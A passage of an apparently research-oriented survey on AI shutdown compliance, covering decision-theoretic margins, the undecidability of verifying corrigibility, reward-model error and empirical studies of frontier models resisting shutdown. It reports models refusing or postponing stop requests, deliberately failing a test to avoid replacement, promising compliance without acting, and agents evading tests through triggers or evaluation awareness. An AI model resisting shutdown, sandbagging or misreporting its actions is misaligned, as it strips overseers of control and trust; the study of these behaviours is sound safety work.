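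Another option is to build a limit into the model on how fast its output can change as its input changes. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a model with 145 million parameters whose output provably changes at most ten times as fast as its input, but it predicted only 21% of tokens correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the provable limit to $10^{264}$. The true rate of change may be far lower, but a guarantee has to use the proven limit.

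Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because more capable models are better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate test prompts from real users' prompts by the model's internal activity in every model it examined. Behaviour can also shift sharply with the wording of a prompt. Thorstad cites experiments in which an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance from roughly 90% to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3.

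A large distance between embeddings doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds a strong internal difference between test and deployment prompts, but adding that difference to a single layer hardly changed what three models did. The constant $b$ reflects the steepest response in any direction, so the theorem may give no guarantee for a shift that would barely change the model's behaviour. Developers can still measure how far the embeddings have moved, and a large move means their test results may not carry over.

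## Checking the condition: what can be computed and what cannot

A margin protects against errors only if someone can show that it is positive. Routine arithmetic is enough when the whole environment fits in a table, but no method works in every case when the agent can be any program.

### An environment written out in full

In a finite MDP, linear programming finds the optimal values. They are the smallest numbers $V(s)$ that satisfy

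$$V(s) \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

With $k$ states and $m$ actions, there are $k$ unknowns and $km$ inequalities. Once the designer has the values, subtraction gives the margin in each state.

Small cases can be solved by hand by guessing a policy and correcting it. Suppose the operator has asked the parcel robot to stop, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot complies, it gets no further reward. If it tries to jam the button, it loses 4 whether or not it succeeds. The attempt works 80% of the time; otherwise the operator shuts the robot down. While the button is jammed, the robot earns 1 per step, but at each step there is a 10% chance that a technician repairs the button, and then the operator asks again.

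1. Guess that the robot complies whenever she asks. Being asked is then worth 0, and being jammed is worth $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.9) = 5.26$.
2. Check the alternative. Trying to jam the button is worth $-4 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 5.26 = -0.21$, which is less than the 0 from complying.
3. No change of action improves on the guess, so it is optimal, and the margin is 0.21.

If the robot loses only 3 by jamming, the second step gives $+0.79$ and the guess is wrong. If the robot tries to jam the button every time, the values of being asked and being jammed depend on each other, and solving the two equations gives 1.20 and 5.83. The margin is $-1.20$ instead of $-0.79$, because the robot can jam the button again after each repair. A checker who looked at only a single act of jamming would underestimate the incentive by a third.

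Polynomial-time methods for solving finite MDPs, with or without discounting, were known before *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). That paper proved that these problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so spreading the work over many processors probably won't speed it up much.

The table must also contain the exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely know. If they know only a range for each, they can compare the least that complying could be worth with the most that avoiding shutdown could be worth. Take the original impatient robot, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a penalty of 1 for jamming, and suppose the chance of a press is between 0.4 and 0.6. Complying is worth at least 1.4 and jamming is worth 1, so the margin in favor of complying is at least 0.4.

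We can find the most an option could be worth by solving an ordinary MDP in which the agent also picks the probabilities, but to find the least, we have to solve a game in which an adversary picks them. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the least is in general as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a family of two-player games of chance. It is not known whether these games can be solved in polynomial time.

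The size of the table is a bigger obstacle. Designers usually describe a state by a list of variables, and every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. A warehouse with 30 doors, each open or shut, has about a billion states even without counting the robot's position. Storing one value per state takes about 9 gigabytes for 30 doors and 9 million gigabytes for 50. Merging states that behave alike would help, but computing the bisimulation distance takes even more work than solving the MDP.

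Better algorithms can't always avoid this growth. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) point out in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that for some very compact descriptions, computing the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description. A method that is fast for the size of the table can therefore be far too slow to use, even when the description that defines the table is short.

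### When the agent sees only part of the state

In a POMDP, the agent has to plan for everything it might observe. Suppose the robot has two actions and can receive either of two signals after each. A plain search tries both actions and both signals that could follow each one, so every step multiplies the number of branches by 4. Ten steps give about a million branches, and fifty give about $10^{30}$. The search needs little memory, though, because it can discard each branch after computing its value.

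Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite version of this problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. They thought a polynomial-time method was even less likely to exist for it than for NP-complete problems. If the agent receives no signals, the problem becomes NP-complete.

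They also showed that even after unlimited calculation beforehand, an agent with modest time and memory most likely can't follow an optimal policy as it goes along. This limit applies to the agent as much as to the person checking it. In a large POMDP, a theorem about optimal policies may describe an agent that nobody can build, so the margin has to cover how far the actual agent falls short of optimal.

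Without a limit on the number of steps, the question becomes undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for the question of whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Their result covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward and the probability of avoiding certain states.

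No program can always check the compliance condition either. Suppose the off state has a fixed value $t$, and the agent can choose between shutting down and carrying on in some POMDP. Accepting shutdown is optimal exactly when carrying on is worth at most $t$, so a program that could always check compliance could also answer the question that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable.

Approximation is another matter, and there the way of counting reward makes a large difference. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, review what is known. Together with the results of Latha and colleagues and Madani and colleagues, it comes to this:

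| Best achievable value in a POMDP | Is it above a given threshold? | Can a program approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard | Yes |
| Discounted reward, no time limit | Undecidable | Yes, to any precision |
| Undiscounted total or average reward | Undecidable | Not in general |
| Chance of ever reaching a given state | Undecidable | Not even to within 1/3 |
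| Chance of avoiding a given state forever | Undecidable | Yes, to any precision |

The last two rows matter for shutdown. No program can always tell whether an agent's best chance of ever jamming its shutdown button is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. But a program can approximate the agent's best chance of avoiding the off state forever.

### What a known margin changes

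Discounting makes approximation possible because it limits what the distant future can contribute. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the rewards from step $n$ onwards add at most

$$e_n = \frac{\gamma^n R}{1-\gamma}$$

to a value or take at most that much away. A designer can therefore ignore everything after $n$ steps, compute the values of complying and of avoiding shutdown over those steps, and subtract. Each value is off by at most $e_n$, so the difference is off by at most $2e_n$. If the designer knows that the true margin is at least $m$ in size, whether positive or negative, then the computed difference has the right sign as soon as $2e_n < m$.

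With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the number of steps needed is:

| Known size of the margin | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 597 |
| 0.05 | 57 | 826 |
| 0.005 | 79 | 1,055 |

Dividing the margin by ten adds only about 22 steps for the impatient agent and 229 for the patient one. But each step multiplies the work of a plain search by 4, so 36 steps give about $5 \times 10^{21}$ branches. Practical algorithms do much better by keeping lower and upper bounds on the value and exploring only where the two are far apart. According to *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024), such methods can solve moderately large discounted problems to any precision.

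The designer doesn't need to know $m$ in advance, because a program can keep increasing $n$ until the computed difference exceeds $2e_n$. The program will eventually stop unless the margin is exactly 0, so for discounted reward the undecidability comes entirely from ties.

This is a problem for utility indifference, which aims for an exact tie. If interfering with the button doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward, the margin is 0 and the program never stops. However long it runs, it cannot confirm that the compensating reward is exactly right rather than slightly too small. The designer has to prove the tie from the formula for the compensating reward. Hudson's transformation avoids this problem for the choice between accepting and rejecting a request, because the two rewards differ by the bonus $\delta$, which the designer sets.

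Without discounting, a late event counts as much as an early one, so calculating only up to a fixed time proves nothing. Fijalkow and colleagues show that one class of POMDPs avoids this problem. In that class, an agent that once knows the state will always know it afterwards. The operator whose frowns hint at her plans fits if she has made up her mind at the start, because her intention is hidden but doesn't change. If she can change her mind without any sign, the agent loses track of her intention and the guarantee no longer applies. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) analyses a different class, in which the agent is sure to learn the full state from time to time, and gives methods that take exponential time.

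### When the agent can be any program

The checks described so far apply to a model with a fixed list of states. Nayebi considers agents in general, because somebody might tamper with a well-designed agent and turn it into almost any program. He proves that no program can always determine whether a given agent in a given environment has any chance of ever violating corrigibility, for example by disabling its off switch. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever.

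1. Suppose that a checker $V$ exists. It takes any agent and environment and always gives the right answer in finite time.
2. Take any computer program $P$. Build an agent that runs $P$ internally, one step at a time, and does nothing else. If $P$ ever stops, the agent disables its off switch.
3. Put this agent in an environment where nothing happens. It misbehaves if and only if $P$ stops.
4. So $V$'s verdict on the agent also settles whether $P$ stops. Since $P$ could be any program, $V$ would solve the halting problem.
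5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Therefore $V$ does not exist.

If $P$ searches for a counterexample to some conjecture about whole numbers, for instance, certifying the agent as safe means proving the conjecture.

A long enough simulation will show that the agent misbehaves if it ever does, but if it never does, the simulation will keep running without the checker ever learning that it can stop.

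In a corollary, Nayebi considers whether AI-assisted oversight, such as a debate between two AI systems before a judge, could help. He models the help as an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly and correctly answers one kind of question. If the agents can consult the oracle too, the same proof shows that a checker with the oracle can't decide what every such agent will do. The same limit applies to a stronger oracle if the agents can also consult it.

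For debate and a related method called amplification, this corollary only repeats the original theorem. Nayebi classifies the records of both methods as ones that an ordinary program can always check, and an oracle for such questions gives a computer no new power. The corollary also assumes that the agent has the same oracle as the checker. Without that assumption, a checker that could solve the halting problem would be able to assess every agent that runs on an ordinary computer.

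The proof also contains a minor error, though the undecidability result still holds. Nayebi places the set of misbehaving agents in a class defined by statements of the form "at every time, X holds", but the formula in his appendix describes the agents that never misbehave. The misbehaving agents belong to the opposite class, defined by statements of the form "at some time, X holds", as the simulation argument suggests.

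### Agents that somebody can check

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but a particular agent may still be checkable. The same limit applies to all software, and engineers still prove properties of individual programs, usually by writing them so that a proof is possible. An agent found on a server is much harder to assess than one run inside a short loop that reads the stop signal before every action and exits when the signal is on. Carey preferred this kind of guarantee, but it still requires an argument that the agent can't rewrite the loop or block the signal.

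The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of internal states, so if its environment is finite too, a checker could in principle follow every possibility until the states start to repeat. This helps little in practice, because 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Nayebi lists three ways forward: restrict agents to a class that a program can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He considers the first unlikely, since people rarely limit what their agents can do. But some ordinary systems already have such limits. For example, a language model that stops after at most 1,000 tokens always finishes within a known time. It loses these limits when developers give it tools, permanent storage and permission to run code.

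### A limited number of steps

The second option leads to Nayebi's most encouraging claim. For a fixed number of steps $H$, an agent counts as safe if its probability of misbehaving within $H$ steps is exactly 0. According to his theorem, a program can decide in randomised polynomial time whether an agent is safe. This means the program may use random numbers, but must finish quickly and be right at least two times in three for *every* agent. Repeated runs can make errors as rare as desired.

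The following example shows that this can't be right without a further assumption, unless many problems believed to be hard are easy. An agent is given a long logical formula with $n$ variables, of the same kind as "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or $z$)". It tosses a coin for each variable to make it true or false, and disables its off switch only if the formula comes out true. This takes few steps, so a modest $H$ is enough. The probability that the agent disables its off switch is 0 exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

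A program that could always decide whether such agents are safe could therefore decide whether a given Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, which is the standard NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, randomised or not, and most complexity theorists expect none exists.

Testing the agent by running it can miss rare misbehavior. If the formula has 30 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, the agent misbehaves about once in a billion runs, so a million test runs will show no misbehavior with probability 99.9%.

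Nayebi's appendix shows where the proof goes wrong. The checker runs the agent repeatedly, estimates the probability of misbehaviour, and declares the agent safe if the estimate is below 1/4. It does enough runs to bring the estimate within 1/2 of the true probability. That isn't accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 0 from one in a billion, or even from 20%. More runs would make the test worse at its stated job, because the estimate for an agent that misbehaves 20% of the time would settle at 20%, and the checker would reliably declare it safe.

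The proof does not assume a minimum probability of misbehaviour. With such an assumption, checking by repeated runs would be feasible. If the checker knows that the agent either never misbehaves within $H$ steps or does so with probability at least $q$, then about $3/q$ runs without misbehaviour are enough to rule out the second case with 95% confidence. For $q = 1\%$, the exact number is 299. The work is polynomial in the size of the problem as long as $1/q$ is. But nobody can guarantee a large $q$ for an agent that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

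Nayebi's checker also adds random noise to the result of each run to protect private data. At his weakest privacy setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the result is either 0 or 1. Keeping the chances of a false alarm and a missed failure each below 5% then takes about 220,000 runs, instead of 299, to tell a 1% failure rate from 0.

He adds that the check can be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor of a fact without revealing anything else, so a developer need not disclose the model's weights. In his construction, though, the developer sends nothing and the auditor runs the whole test alone, so the auditor must already have the agent, or at least some way of running it.

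### What clean test runs establish

The figure of 3 comes from a short calculation. If the agent misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. So 1,000 runs without a failure bound the rate at about 0.3%, and a million bound it at about three in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

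These bounds can look more reassuring than they are. An agent that passes a million tests and then performs ten million tasks a day could still misbehave 30 times a day. A tester would need about 3.2 billion clean runs to bound the failure rate of the agent with the 30-variable formula at its true value, and would probably see a failure before finishing. With 100 variables, the tester would need about $4 \times 10^{30}$ runs, so in practice testing would never find a failure.

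The rule also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. It does not protect against an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test, and it covers only runs of the length tested. For example, an agent that counts its steps and disables the switch at step $H + 1$ passes every test of $H$ steps.

A proven margin can replace a lot of testing. If complying with shutdown earns 2 more expected reward than avoiding it, and the agent's planning falls short of optimal by at most 0.002, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at most 0.1%. Establishing the same bound by testing would take about 3,000 runs in which the agent never avoids shutdown. But the proof requires the reward function and a model of the environment, which testing does not.

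### Checking a trained policy

When training has finished and the policy no longer changes, the checker can stop asking what the agent has an incentive to do and ask what it does. This requires a model of the environment but no reward function. Fixing the policy $\pi$ turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the probability $h(s)$ of ever jamming the button from state $s$ satisfies

$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, h(s'),$$

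with $h = 1$ in the states where the agent has jammed it and $h = 0$ in those from which it never can. These are linear equations, one for each remaining state, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

The number of states is again the limit. If the policy is a neural network, the checker has to run it once in every state. At 10,000 runs per second, checking the billion states of the 30-door warehouse would take about 30 hours, and checking a 50-door warehouse would take more than 3,000 years. The model that Fatmi and colleagues analysed has 111,294 states, only about as many as a 17-door warehouse.

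Examining the network directly, instead of listing the states, can also be as hard as solving a logical formula. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, a unit that outputs $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$", and $1 - x$ computes "not $x$". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so a network can contain a formula and jam the button only on inputs that make it true. Deciding whether *any* input leads a network to jam the button is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Many particular networks may be far easier to check than this worst case.

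Computing a policy's exact expected reward is harder still if the policy sees only part of the state. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, even for a compact policy and a limited number of steps. PP includes questions such as whether more than half of a vast number of coin-toss sequences lead to some outcome. Estimating the reward is much easier, since the average over many runs comes close to it. Only the last digits are hard to get right, and they matter only when the margin is tiny.

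Verification tools also exist for partially observed models. Fijalkow and colleagues describe how two of them, PRISM and Storm, compute reliable lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching a given set of states. The tools do this by replacing the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite selection. If the upper bound for jamming the button is 0.1%, no policy in that model can jam it with a higher probability. But the gap between the bounds may never close, however long the program runs, and the upper bound may stay too high to be useful.

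None of this can be computed for a large language model working in an open environment. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4,699}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and nobody has a table of how the world responds to each output. Developers therefore depend mainly on test runs.

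## What training and testing show about learned agents

A theorem about a reward function applies to a trained agent only if the agent has learned to pursue that reward, and training may not produce such an agent. The reward used in training is often a network's estimate of what people want, and the estimate can be wrong where the designers had little data. An agent can also earn full reward throughout training while pursuing a different goal, which can be detected only when the agent's situation changes.

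### When the reward is an estimate

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They judge the reward model by its average error on data of the kind it learned from. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the value, under the intended reward, that an agent gives up by optimising the learned reward instead.

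Suppose the parcel robot's designers train a reward model on 10,000 situations, only one of which shows the robot working with a jammed button. The intended reward in that situation is $-1$ per step, but the learned reward is $+1 $ because sorting parcels with a jammed button looks much like sorting them with a working one. The learned reward is exact in the other 9,999 situations, so the average error is 2/10,000, or 0.0002.

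Then the operator asks the robot to stop. Being off is worth 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, jamming the button and continuing to run is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the learned reward and $-9$ under the intended one, counting from the next step. The learned reward therefore favours jamming the button by 9, although the designers meant it to favour complying by the same margin.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data include every situation. The rarer the important situations are, the lower the average error must be. The robot complies as long as the error in the jammed state stays below 1, which is guaranteed only if the average error is below 0.0001. If jammed buttons made up one situation in a million, the average would have to be below 0.000001. If the data contained no jammed buttons, even an average error of zero would not guarantee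 that the robot complies.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage using the reward model's error on its own training data and a coefficient for how far the agent's behaviour has moved away from that data. A standard coefficient divides how often the agent visits each situation by how often that situation appears in the data, squares the result, and averages over the data. For a robot that spends nearly all its time with a jammed button, the coefficient is about 10,000, and the reward model's mean squared error on the training data is 0.0004. The square root of their product is 2, which equals the reward model's error in the jammed state.

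According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising an imperfect reward usually improves performance on the true objective at first and then makes it worse. The robot would first learn to sort faster, which earns more under both the imperfect reward and the true one. The two rewards differ only for jammed buttons, so the error does no harm until the robot is capable enough to jam one.

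*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests one remedy, which is to retrain the reward model as the agent changes, giving more weight to examples that resemble what the agent now does. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers, but the method can only reweight existing examples. If the data included only one example of a jammed shutdown button, a single human judgement would count thousands of times over. If it included none, there would be nothing to reweight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another remedy, averaging several reward models so that no single model's errors dominate, but models trained on the same data can still share an error. For shutdown, the designers would do better to deliberately collect human judgements about resistance in simulation.

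Training can also be slow when the margin has the right sign but is small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives the agent's likely answers nearly equal rewards. A reward model that correctly ranked complying above jamming, but only by a little, could therefore take a very long time to change what the agent does.

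### Other goals that fit the same training

Even a perfect reward constrains an agent's goal only in the situations that training includes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) calls a reward function training-compatible if everything the trained agent did in training is optimal under it. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both training-compatible. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

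Krakovna and Kramár consider an agent that arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so a goal can give them any rewards and still fit the training. As in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the proof swaps two rewards, here the reward for shutdown and the reward of a state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but the other reward on every visit. If the discounted number of visits is above 1, the swap turns a goal that favoured shutdown into one that favours carrying on. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, as in the earlier theorem.

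More states qualify when the agent is more patient, that is, when its discount factor $\gamma$ is higher. If a state is $k$ steps away and the agent can stay there, the discounted number of visits is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 1 only for states one step away at $\gamma = 0.5$, for states up to 22 steps away at $\gamma = 0.9$, and for states up to 459 steps away at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The share can be far above the bound, because shutdown gives a reward only once in this model, whereas the off state in Turner and colleagues' graph gives one at every step. For example, an agent might have a single neighbouring state where it can stay, with both rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, shutting down is best only if its reward is more than ten times the other, which has a probability of 5%. The theorem alone would allow a probability as high as 50%.

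Krakovna and Kramár list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. They also assume finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor, no negative rewards, and no way for the agent to return to any state it saw in training. The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that receives negative reward in every state except shutdown would prefer to shut down.

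The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in situations it didn't include, and CoinRun gives this some support. The agent there learned a simple rule, though the wrong one, rather than an arbitrary goal that fit its training. The practical question is then which simple rule an agent learns about shutdown. If nobody ever interrupted it during training, "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone asks you to stop" fit its training equally well. Thorstad accepts that including many shutdown requests in training could improve safety, though he denies that the theorem shows this.

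Training text can also directly give a model an attitude toward its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then acted as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user asked several times for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the migration and cited the troubleshooting context it had built up. A judge model scored the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. The trained model argued for staying available but did not refuse or deceive. Training can also have the opposite effect, as the DReST results showed.

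### Interrupting agents at work

Theory does not establish which goals today's models have learned, so researchers test how they behave. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) start with recordings of agents at work. They cut a recording partway through, insert a request to stop, and let the model under test respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked, which shows whether an authorised operator sent it. The researchers block any further work the model proposes.

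The recordings came from 50 bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 50 sessions between developers and a coding assistant (SWE-chat). Combining these with six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software-bug tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer-session tests. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

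Four models had no recorded non-compliance on SWE-chat in about 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, the $3/n$ rule would put an upper bound of 0.1% on each model's failure rate. But the tests come from only 50 sessions, and a model may respond similarly throughout a session. In the worst case, the tests count as only 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6%.

The wording of the request made a large difference to compliance. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency and 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, its highest rate of non-compliance, 18.2%, came from a plain request to stop. Not all of this was resistance, since across the models, 46% of the non-compliant replies to that request agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

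### Who sent the request

An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, so some doubt about a request is reasonable. The signature check lets the agent verify that the request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the check, and reported that Anthropic's Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23.0%.

Part of that rise comes from a change in scoring. The main tests did not count a reply as non-compliance if it neither stopped nor continued the work, such as an empty or garbled reply, but the runs without a check counted every reply that failed to stop. The first two columns below apply the second rule to both sets of Terminal-Bench 2 results. The last column shows how often each model stopped when the researchers planted a request to stop in data that the agent read during a task. In that test, stopping is a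 mistake.

| Model | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

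Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the signature. The seventh, DeepSeek, did much worse, perhaps because the check came with stricter rules about reply format.

Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones, and Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents trade one failure for the other. The trade-off looks weaker when the wording is held constant. All the planted requests used the same text, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. When that text arrived as a genuine request, Kimi and DeepSeek always stopped and Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time, but each obeyed at most 5 of the 32 planted copies, so these models often distinguished an order from a line in a file. The comparison is rough because each model received only 32 planted requests.

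The models sometimes failed to comply even after the system had verified the signature on a request. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply in roughly 1.1% of the tests with a verified request and 2.0% of the rest. Tests with a verified request still accounted for 61% of non-compliant replies, because the models checked the signature in about 74% of all tests. Since the models chose when to check, these figures don't show that checking caused the difference.

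### Reasons the models give

Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent called the request suspicious in 39% of these replies and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave no reason in 52%. In some replies, the agent treated the order to stop as a deadline. For example, after a warning about its token budget, Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

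A model's stated reason is also model output, and it may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. Most of the replies that called a request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check, which would have shown whether the request was genuine. The replies don't show whether Qwen doubted the request and failed to think of checking it, or produced a plausible excuse for finishing the task.

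*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what agents say and what they do. In its tests, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up access to a system or report its own mistake. The agent's words matched its actions in only 43% of the episodes with self-preserving behaviour. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, so someone who read only the conversation would have counted those episodes as compliance.

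### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

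An instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated resistance in the two OpenAI models, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling it that shutdown came first even if the task was unfinished lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". In a smaller replication by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown.

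A rival explanation is that the models were trying to follow conflicting orders, to finish a task and to allow shutdown, without being told clearly enough which came first. A team at Google DeepMind tested this by adding instructions that told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive in that setting, but it is consistent with the blocking inequality, which does not require such a drive. An agent that values only the answers to its maths problems has a reason to avoid shutdown until it has handed them in, and an instruction that ranks shutdown above the answers removes that reason.

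The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give both explanations some support. They counted self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes with 15 models, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded 1.1% in the main *ShutdownMod* tests. Much of the gap comes from how the experiments were designed. Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the agent instead of ordering it to stop, and wrote their basic scenarios to encourage self-preservation, for instance by having nobody review what the agent did. They also counted it as self-preservation when an agent protested and then complied, or handed the decision back to the person. Handing the decision back made up 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, and many operators would welcome that response.

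The rates still changed with the terms of the blocking inequality. The agent blocked the required step in 24% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced a restricted mode and so had less to lose. The effort needed to resist also seems to matter. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, and so could block it by doing nothing, 82% of self-preserving episodes ended with the step blocked. Fewer than half did when the agent had to intervene to stop the step.

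Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their own replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Unclear instructions don't easily explain that difference. In another pair, agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, which an employee might also hesitate to delete. When a cost cut threatened an ordinary piece of software, agents resisted in 64% of episodes, at least as often as when it threatened the agent itself (51%).

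According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A reward function that gave an agent nothing to gain from its own survival would not remove either motive.

Earlier studies differ on how threats affect an agent's behaviour. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Hopman and colleagues (2026) found that a threat of deletion increased covert misbehaviour by Gemini 3 Pro under one modified prompt. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues (2026) found that announcing a permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke a rule to take a shortcut. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, and Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of a threat also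 varied widely between models in their own tests.

### From behaviour to a margin

If an agent maximises some reward, a refusal to shut down shows that its margin was negative in that situation, by its own estimates, but not which term made it negative. The agent may value continuing highly, expect to lose nothing by resisting, or think the request is probably fake. Compliance could likewise come from a reward that favours obedience, a trained habit, or a belief that resistance would fail.

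Researchers can learn more by changing one term at a time. Suppose an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 faces a 50% chance that its shutdown button will be pressed. It blocks the press when doing so lowers its score by 1, but not when doing so lowers it by 5. If the agent maximises its score, it must value staying on between 2 and 10 points more than being off. The tests in which Cullen's team offered models a lower score in exchange for a later shutdown resemble this design, though the models' choices had no real consequences.

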